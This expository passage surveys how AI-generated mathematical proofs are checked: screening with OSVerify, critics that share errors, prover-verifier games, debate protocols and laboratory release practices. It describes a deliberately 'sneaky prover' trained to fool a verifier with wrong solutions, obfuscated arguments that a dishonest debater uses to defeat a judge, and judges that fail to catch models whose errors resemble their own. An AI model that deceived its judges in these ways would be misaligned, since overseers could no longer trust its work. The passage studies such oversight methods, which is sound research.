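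6. **Rederive the critical step without looking.** A step can seem obvious merely because one has just read it. For the remainder-3 version, the reviewer would find that (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. A product of numbers that leave remainder 1 therefore leaves remainder 1 as well, so an odd number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that does the same. For line 4, the attempt fails, because (4a + 3)(4b + 3) = 4(4ab + 3a + 3b + 2) + 1. Two factors that leave remainder 3 can produce a number that leaves remainder 1.
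7. **Record a verdict on every step.** Mark it *confirmed* if it follows as written, *repairable* if it is true and the reviewer can supply what is missing, and *broken* if it does not follow and the reviewer has no repair. This stops anyone from mistaking "I found no errors" for "I checked everything". Line 4 is broken and the other lines are confirmed. A step that the reviewer cannot settle gets no mark, and until someone settles it the theorem remains a candidate.

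The claim in the example happens to be true. One can prove it by taking N = (2p₁p₂…p_k)² + 1 instead, because, by a classical theorem, every prime factor of an even square plus 1 leaves remainder 1. But that is a new proof, and a reviewer should check it from the beginning.

Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who follow these seven steps find more errors than those who read as usual. The steps are also slow. Reviewers of a long paper may have time to rederive only a few lemmas, so where they start matters more.

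### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results need very little of this. The Jacobian conjecture was a well-known problem about maps that take several complex numbers and return the same number of values, each given by a polynomial. The determinant of the matrix of such a map's partial derivatives is called the *Jacobian*. If the Jacobian is nonzero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse, also given by polynomials.

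On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a very casual post on X. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. With *u* standing for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to these three values:

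- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A map that sends two different points to the same place cannot have an inverse. This one sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as one can see at a glance. It also sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) there. At that point xy is −3/2, so *u* and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the three values are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

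The reader still has to confirm that the Jacobian is constant, which takes more algebra but no ideas. After working out the nine derivatives and expanding the determinant, everything cancels except −2. A computer algebra program can do this almost at once, and Ramos and colleagues also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Finding the map was much harder. In a post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the Jacobian of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

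A reader can verify the counterexample without knowing how Fable found it. A day after the announcement, Tao published a post explaining why such a map might exist. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, and the counterexample is a restricted version of this multiplication. Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why one of the restrictions works so well, but readers don't need one to check the calculation.

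Checking was this easy because the announcement supplied the counterexample it claimed existed, and a short calculation could test it. The reviewer still had to compare the stated conditions with those in the conjecture, as in the first step of the procedure. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. A counterexample there might be just as easy to check, but a proof that none exists would have to rule out infinitely many maps, and someone would have to check its reasoning line by line.

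## Machine screening before expert review

Few candidate theorems are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. Referees spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, and in that time a model can write far more candidates than they could read. Most of these may be invalid, as were most of the Erdős solutions that passed Aletheia's check of its own work. Having models discard bad candidates before an expert sees them could therefore save experts time.

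When a machine screen passes an invalid candidate, an expert loses some time checking it. Rejecting a valid candidate is usually a much worse mistake where valid candidates are rare, because nobody reads the rejects and the theorem may be lost.

### Reviews needed per valid theorem

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the expert work that remains after screening. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, FNR (the false rejection rate) the share of valid candidates that the screen discards, and TNR (the true rejection rate) the share of invalid candidates that it discards.

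Out of N candidates, pN are valid, and pN(1 − FNR) of these pass the screen. The other (1 − p)N are invalid, and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) of these pass. Experts have to review both groups. Dividing the total by the number of valid candidates that pass gives:

reviews per valid theorem kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 candidates are valid and the false rejection rate is 5%. The screen keeps 19 of the 20 valid candidates. With a true rejection rate of 35.9%, it also passes about 628 of the 980 invalid ones, so experts review about 647 candidates, or about 34 for each valid theorem that passes. Raising the true rejection rate to 62.3% reduces that ratio to about 20. Without a screen, experts would review 50 candidates for each valid theorem.

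Even with the better screen, 95% of the candidates that experts read are invalid, so passing is very weak evidence that a theorem is correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of a screen, because in this example a screen that rejected everything would be right 98% of the time but find no theorems. The benefit of the better screen also depends heavily on *p*. If half the candidates were valid, the same improvement would only reduce the work from about 1.7 reviews per theorem to 1.4.

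The formula treats all reviews as equally long and all experts as infallible. Experts can often reject a bad proof faster than they can confirm a good one, so screening may save a smaller share of hours than of reviews.

### Proposing errors and checking them

Both true rejection rates in the example come from experiments by Nie and colleagues. The lower one is for voting, in which a model judges the same solution 16 times and the screen rejects it if enough votes are negative. Using 64 votes instead of 16 did not raise the rate on those problems. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives a proof a negative vote, but they don't help it detect an error it keeps missing.

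Their alternative, OSVerify, divides the work between two roles:

1. A *proposer* reads the solution and lists possible errors, with the location of each and the reason it might be fatal. It then splits the solution into two parts and each part into two more, and searches each part separately with the full text still in view.
2. A *validator* receives the problem, the solution and one alleged error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times.
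3. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one alleged error receives. The screen rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Checking an alleged error should be easier than finding one, because the validator looks at one place instead of searching the whole solution. The proposer can flag anything doubtful, since a false allegation does no harm if the validator dismisses it. In one test, a model that judged whole solutions ranked an invalid one as worse than a valid one 68% of the time. When the same model judged alleged errors, it ranked a substantial one above a harmless one 90% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which alleged errors were substantial.

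Nie and colleagues also trained the validator on 1,687 alleged errors by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs earning a reward become more likely. For valid solutions, the right verdict on an allegation was "not substantial." For invalid solutions, they gave the untrained validator a reference answer and kept an allegation as substantial if at least three of five votes confirmed it. During training, the validator did not receive the reference answer. Its reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

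### How well OSVerify works

The table gives the true rejection rates when each screen may wrongly reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Every role uses gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025.

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V (competition-level problems) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
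| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With OSVerify, experts would have to read 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than with voting, and 57% fewer with the trained validator.

Training may have raised the validator's score on Putnam100 partly by teaching it to recognise a polished human style, because the valid solutions in that set are official ones and models wrote all the invalid ones. Models wrote every solution in H2V, and training did not help there. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the H2V result to the untrained validator already catching nearly every error the proposer found. The modest improvement on FirstProof-Eval, which contains no training problems, is probably a better measure of the benefit of training.

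A more general problem is that Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result, which nobody can do with new candidates. In a fairer test, they set the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming at a false rejection rate of 5%. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. That is reassuring, but they ran this test only on Putnam problems. The test also shows that a validator can repeat the same mistake across votes. For each of the two official solutions that OSVerify wrongly rejected, all 16 votes had confirmed the same false allegation.

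The test sets are small too. With 35 valid research solutions, a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. A screen that really rejected 10% of valid solutions would stay within that limit by chance about 12% of the time.

Nie and colleagues used weak models as verifiers to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. This is a reasonable way to study the frontier of research, where problems are too hard for even the best model. But it doesn't show how well the best models catch one another's subtler errors.

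Anyone who screens their own candidates needs to know the false rejection rate. Sampling the rejects is an impractical way to measure it because so few of them are valid. In the example above, the better screen would reject more than 600 candidates, of which one would be valid. A much easier method is to mix known valid proofs in with the candidates and count how many of them the screen rejects. If the screen passes 59 out of 59, one can be 95% confident that its false rejection rate is below 5% for proofs of that kind. The known proofs should match the candidates in difficulty and style, and they should be too recent for the models to have learned them.

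### Errors in research papers

For research papers, Nie and colleagues switched to the strongest commercial models. They ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision.

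This is an excellent result for an assistant to reviewers, but a screen that rejected every paper with a real mistake would have rejected all 11. Screening therefore depends heavily on how well the validator distinguishes minor errors from substantial ones, which is partly a guess about whether somebody can repair the proof. Nie and colleagues do not report how many false alarms came with the real mistakes, so it is unclear how much work the experts had to do.

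OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. People had missed the mistake, as had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review. In another project, Nie and colleagues used OSVerify's verdicts to steer an agent that searches for proofs. The agent proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a framework that connects many results in number theory, and experts confirmed the proofs.

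AI critics can be useful without a special framework. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. About eight hours later, Vakil reported problems that readers had found with the help of various AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), but someone still had to judge whether the problems were fatal.

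### When critics share the author's blind spots

A model that checks proofs is of little use if it overlooks the same errors as the model that wrote them, which is most likely when the two are the same model. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level theorems, reports that a model tended to accept its own arguments when it checked a proof in the same session in which it wrote it. In a separate session, the model had no memory of the first attempt but still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs.

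*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques of their own proofs with critiques by another model. A proof-writing system was run on 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its votes were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so the vote count was of little use in telling good proofs from bad ones. Rankings based on the other model's critiques placed a correct proof above an incorrect one with a probability of 0.85 to 0.90.

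Paparas and colleagues used this to choose between the two proofs of each theorem. The second model critiqued the first model's proof eight times, and the system switched to the second proof if four or fewer of the critiques judged the first correct. The models solved 54% and 55% of the problems separately, and 71% with this rule. Always choosing a correct proof when there was one would have raised this to 72.3%. These figures rely on grading by a third Gemini model, which had the published proof for comparison but could still have missed a mistake that Gemini models tend to share.

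A second critic helps less the more its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose each critic misses 30% of invalid proofs. If their errors are independent, only 9% of invalid proofs get past both. If the second critic misses 80% of the invalid proofs that the first missed, 24% get past both, and the second critic has hardly helped. It may even do harm, because every critic that can reject proofs increases the risk of rejecting a valid one.

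The best evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. When models graded other models' answers, they inflated the scores of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

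Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

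These findings may not carry over fully to proofs. A multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong answer that would also attract most people, while a long proof can go wrong in many places. The two Gemini models overlapped less than these studies might suggest. But the problem also appears outside multiple-choice tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge on grading tasks and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human graders could all have contributed.

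Unstated conventions also cause trouble in mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several verifiers on 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. Across three trials, ordinary judges built on GPT-5.4 consistently missed the flaws in invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. A stricter agent did better but still rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs. That false rejection rate of 27% is far too high where valid theorems are rare. The agent rejected one of the three because it read a condition on matrices literally, while the human expert assumed, as is usual in that field, that the diagonal entries were positive.

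A critic may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scored only 65.1 out of 100 when its explanation and the location it gave for the error also had to be right. Scores based on the verdict alone were substantially higher. An expert who starts from the critic's explanation may therefore look for the error in the wrong place.

One can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept a statement and its negation, they must share at least one mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts such contradictions to get a lower bound on shared error. The method cannot detect a shared mistake that is consistent with everything else the models accept, such as a false lemma that every model tends to accept. Reviewers should worry about this kind of mistake in particular.

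It seems best to choose critics from different developers, and they don't all need to be expensive. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, though up to 25% less consistent. With better prompts, one small model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weaker critic with different blind spots could be more useful than a stronger one that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof, but nobody seems to have tested this on research proofs.

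### Training models to write checkable proofs

Another approach is to train the model to produce work that people can judge more easily. An early OpenAI experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed why this might be necessary. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

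Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller *verifier*. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover then learned two roles, both rewarded for convincing the verifier. The helpful prover had to do this with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover with incorrect ones. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool.

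Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training for readability also made the prover less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*).

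Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their tests with small models, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their method requires only that the rewritten solution keep the same final answer, so its reasoning may differ from the original's, much as OpenAI's Lean proof differed from its written one.

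Both methods require training problems with known answers, since the sneaky role makes no sense otherwise. They also assume that a solution with the right answer is correct, which is often false for proofs. Both use a small model as a stand-in for a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised at how well that worked, but training failed when the verifier was as large as the prover and when it was about 10,000 times smaller. There is little reason yet to assume that 45-second judgements of school problems predict how well experts will judge a new theorem.

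### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In a *debate*, one model presents an argument, a second model attacks it, and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. Suppose the first model presents a proof with 1,024 steps. It splits the proof in half, and the second model picks one half to challenge. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds the judge has to check only one step. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard questions in this way, as long as both debaters had unlimited power.

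In a real debate, an opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, an objection that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano raised in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a number *x* is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor *x* to know which. If the opponent picks an interval at random, it will probably pick one without a factor and lose.

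The opponent could present the fast test instead, but then the judge has to trust the theorem that justifies the test. The dishonest debater can reply that the theorem's proof must contain an error somewhere, and the two sides look much alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano called such cases *obfuscated arguments*, and they had seen people produce them in debates about physics problems.

One remedy is to make the author write out the entire argument, so that the opponent can look for the error in a finite text. Brown-Cohen and others showed in 2024 that such debates can work with limited computing power. But these debates lose the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to write or read the whole argument. A written proof already spells out the entire argument, except where it has gaps. The problem returns if the author fills each gap with further claims that nobody can easily check.

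Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own reply, *prover–estimator debate*, changes the opponent's job. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the estimator's mistakes.

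In the example, the estimator can give each interval a 90% chance of being free of factors, while giving no chance that all ten are. The prover does not know where the factors are either, so whichever interval it picks, the estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. After another division into ten, the estimate is probably off by only one point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

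Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average, with computing effort comparable to the prover's, if each division produces only a few claims. They also prove that an honest prover can win under two further assumptions. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim that could come up, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

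An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and someone concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is only 4, regardless of the number of studies.

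A mathematical proof is usually much less stable, because every step is necessary. For a proof with 50 such steps, ρ is 50, so small doubts about the steps can add up to a large doubt about the theorem, as an earlier section showed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each division, and a proof that needs all of its steps never meets that condition. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. This precaution is sensible when a system might be deceiving its judges, but it would make a screen for rare valid theorems reject some of the theorems it is meant to find.

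## How expert review is divided, recorded and published

After screening, experts still have to divide up the reading of the remaining candidates. One referee can handle a short paper, but a release of hundreds of manuscripts needs many reviewers. Anyone who later relies on a theorem has to be able to find out which parts of its proof reviewers checked.

### Reviewing a formal proof in stages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALTCS*, built a test set of 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Five experts, all with several papers at the field's leading conferences, reviewed proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to write. They worked in stages:

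1. The model drew up a map of the published proof, with a point for each intermediate result and arrows showing which results depend on which.
2. Experts checked that the map followed the paper's proof and that the statement at each point agreed with the paper.
3. The model proved the points in Lean one at a time, in order of dependency.
4. After each one, an expert checked that the Lean proof was rigorous, followed the paper's argument, and used no `sorry` or added axioms.
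5. Once the proof was complete, another expert reviewed it from beginning to end and fixed any remaining problems.

Lean can check that the steps are valid, so the experts' main contribution was to compare the formal proof with the written one. As far as is known, nobody had done this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof before its release. The two versions turned out to differ. If experts approve the statements early, they can also correct a mistranslated lemma before the model builds on it.

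An average proof has about 30 points, so the whole set has over 4,200, or roughly 850 for each expert. Every proof went through all the stages, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much the final review adds.

Other results from the same project support checking statements separately from proofs. With eight attempts per theorem, the best model wrote a formal statement equivalent to the experts' version for 11.2% of the theorems. When the experts supplied the statement, the best model proved 28.7%. The 11.2% is probably a little low, because a program had to prove each equivalence and may have missed some. Still, models seem to be at least as weak at writing formal statements as at proving them.

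Wang and colleagues also had models propose 64 new theorems. Experts judged whether each was new and valuable before the models tried to prove it, and only six passed both the experts' evaluation and the proof check. The main problem was a lack of novelty. Judging value first makes sense when most candidates are dull, because it avoids checking proofs of theorems that experts would reject anyway.

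### The review of the unit distance disproof

Erdős's unit distance conjecture implies that the largest number of unit distances among *n* points grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument. The technical paper lists OpenAI as its only author.

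OpenAI then privately asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine of them, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, wrote a companion paper without the company's direct involvement, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). It opens with a short proof, which they simplified and somewhat generalised, and credits several earlier mathematicians with the crucial ideas. Each of the nine also adds signed remarks, so readers can distinguish what the whole group vouches for from what one member thinks.

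Rewriting a proof is a demanding way to check it, because reviewers struggle to simplify steps they don't understand. Rewriting confirms the theorem, but not necessarily every line of the original proof.

The review was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the reviewers, and they never saw the model's original output. They worked from a file that the model had generated in one attempt and that people had then edited with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewers therefore could not judge how much the editing had contributed. These limits don't weaken the proof, which anyone can now read.

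Two projects later wrote the proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version with 14,831 lines, and a separate system, Aleph Prover, produced one with about 33,000. Both assume the same two older results, one due to Golod and Shafarevich and the other to Shafarevich alone, without proving them in Lean. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the older results are true. Nobody seems to have published a single record of what all these people checked, but it might look like this:

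| Claim | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|
| The theorem follows from the two older results | Lean, in two separate formal proofs |
| The Lean versions of the older results match their sources | One of the two teams, by hand |
| The older results are true | Readers of the original papers, but not Lean in either project |
| The written argument is correct | Nine outside mathematicians, in their own version |
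| The edited file matches the model's original output | No outside expert |

### How journals handled AxiomProver's proofs

In May 2026, Axiom Math told a reporter that five leading journals had accepted papers built on proofs by its system, AxiomProver (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*). Researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language. It translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker verifies. Mathematicians then write an article explaining the result, and the journal receives both the article and the Lean proof.

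This fits existing journal practice, because the article has human authors who can answer a referee's questions. Axios does not report whether any referee opened the Lean files. AxiomProver translates the problem into Lean as well as proving it, so the most important check is whether the Lean statement matches the article's theorem. Acceptance by five journals shows that editors will publish such papers, but is weak evidence that anyone outside the company made that check.

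Several groups of mathematicians want named people to remain responsible for a paper, however it was checked. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, makes recommendations to individuals, institutions, government and industry. According to a summary by the London Mathematical Society, it recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the correctness of their results. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that the declaration also favours extra scrutiny for AI proofs, on the grounds that their errors are subtle and hard to spot, which is plausible but untested.

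In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss research practice. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large groups list who did the investigation, validation, writing and so on, as laboratory scientists do. If a paper does not separate these roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for what it claims, even if a proof assistant or an AI system has checked it. Axiom's papers can meet this standard, but a paper whose only author is a company can meet it only if the company names somebody who takes responsibility for the paper.

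### What the September 2026 recommendations ask of laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had produced many significant results, but gave no details. It had also approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent body of nine unpaid members, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with support from the Institute for Advanced Study. One member, Hairer (2026), acknowledges in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that laboratories are free to ignore their advice.

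AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the document assumes that they will carry on. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For results that nobody yet understands, the laboratory should:

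- search the literature and cite earlier sources for the ideas in the proof, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- deposit it in a repository that no laboratory controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of later changes;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
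- formalise the proof as far as possible and state clearly what remains unformalised;
- explain how it chose the problem and, when it releases many results at once, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

The request about citations is probably partly a response to an episode in August, when OpenAI released ten results in a paper of almost 250 pages. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One result, on packing balls in spaces of very high dimension, relied on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. A proof checker could not have found the citation fault, because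 it checks only whether a derivation is valid.

The last request gives reviewers information they need to estimate what share of candidates are valid. That share determines how far they should trust a passed check, and nobody can estimate it from successes alone.

AGMAI also wants laboratories to pay for the work of understanding their results. Existing nonprofit organisations would distribute the money, so that neither the laboratories nor AGMAI would decide who gets it. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as ways of spending it, as well as fair access to the technology.

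### What 600 replies can show

AGMAI collected opinions through an open form on its website and received more than 600 replies in about eight days. It says a "clear plurality" of them supported its recommendations. A plurality is the largest group, which may be less than half.

Even a large majority of replies would not show what most mathematicians think, because the respondents chose whether to reply. Suppose that 30% of mathematicians strongly object to the way laboratories release results and are four times as likely as the others to fill in a form about it. They would then send about 63% of the replies, whether the form drew 600 replies or 6,000.

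The form's questions also covered only OpenAI's pending release, but the recommendations are meant for any laboratory whose models could have a large effect on mathematics. AGMAI promised not to publish replies without consent, so outsiders can't count the replies themselves or see which recommendations respondents disagreed on.

The survey is better evidence of what arguments people make than of how many people hold each view. A reply that points out a flaw in a proposal is useful however few people agree with it. *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), launched in October, relies on this more openly and is not meant to be rigorous. It asks for free-form answers, which are published, and also asks about respondents' place in the research community and the economy, so readers can see who gives which reasons. Its respondents are self-selected too, but readers are unlikely to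 mistake the results for a vote.

### OpenAI's practice and the cost of checking

OpenAI consulted AGMAI before its October release and says it drew on the recommendations. The table compares some of those recommendations with what OpenAI describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's practice in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued, as a step towards better tools for scientists |
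| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while looking into community-hosted ones |
| Record later changes | Published rules for revising and citing papers |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Formalise as far as possible | Published Lean proofs for many results and promised more |
| Report failures on comparable problems | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
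| Fund human understanding through nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

OpenAI followed some of the advice but went against the request that AGMAI put first. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) considered that disqualifying. AHM (2026) called publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

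A related complaint is that laboratories leave the checking to people they do not pay. About 400 of the manuscripts had no machine check of their main result, and referees say an average paper takes them eight to ten hours. Reading each manuscript once would take 3,200 to 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one referee. OpenAI estimates that an average result took the computing equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so a model can produce a proof faster and far more cheaply than a referee can read it.

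OpenAI does not seem to have answered this complaint directly. Its closest response is a promise to fund events about major results and to provide better citations and clearer writing in future releases. These steps should help with famous problems like the Unique Games Conjecture, but they seem unlikely to attract readers to the hundreds of lesser manuscripts. OpenAI does not mention paying anyone to check those manuscripts in its announcement.

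Harvard CMSA recommends that university departments give credit, including in hiring and promotion, for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It admits that the transition may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

### Open forums and registries

In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026), a mathematician at the University of Naples, proposes checking proofs in public on a website of the same name. People can post AI-generated proofs there, and others can point out gaps, suggest corrections, identify known results, or certify that a proof seems right. The site would record separately who generated a result, who verified it and who made it understandable, because these contributions may deserve different kinds of credit. It would also show what models have already tried, which could save others from paying to repeat the same attempts.

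Trombetti has posted several papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked all their details himself and hopes that someone who cares about the problems will.

The weak point of the plan is that nobody on an open forum has to read anything. A journal editor chases referees, but on a forum the proofs most in need of checking may attract no readers. A page with no objections could mean that five experts found nothing wrong or that no expert looked. Trombetti wants results to acquire a "collective mathematical confidence" over time, but a total of approvals would hide this difference. The site would be more useful if readers recorded which steps they had checked, even when they had no comment.

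Palomar, a registry for Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, has a narrower aim. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that a submission contains a short file with the formal statement, the proof, and a description in ordinary language. Comparator, the tool used on the Riemann proof, checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. A language model then judges whether the description matches the statement. Tao stresses that this falls well short of peer review, since no person has to assess the result's accuracy, novelty or interest. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries used and the review comments.

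### Choices in designing a review

There is more evidence for approving the statement and the proof separately than for any other division of the review. In OpenAI's October release, about 13% of the results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A rule base for law or medicine needs a third approval, from whoever has authority over the axioms.

There is also good evidence that producers overlook faults in their own work. OpenAI was confident in one of its answers to the First Proof challenge until outside experts judged it incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Most of the Erdős solutions that passed Aletheia's check of its own work were also flawed. These cases don't prove that independence mattered, because an extra reader inside the company might have found the same faults. Still, it is a fairly safe judgement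 that a laboratory with a result to announce should not choose the reviewers.

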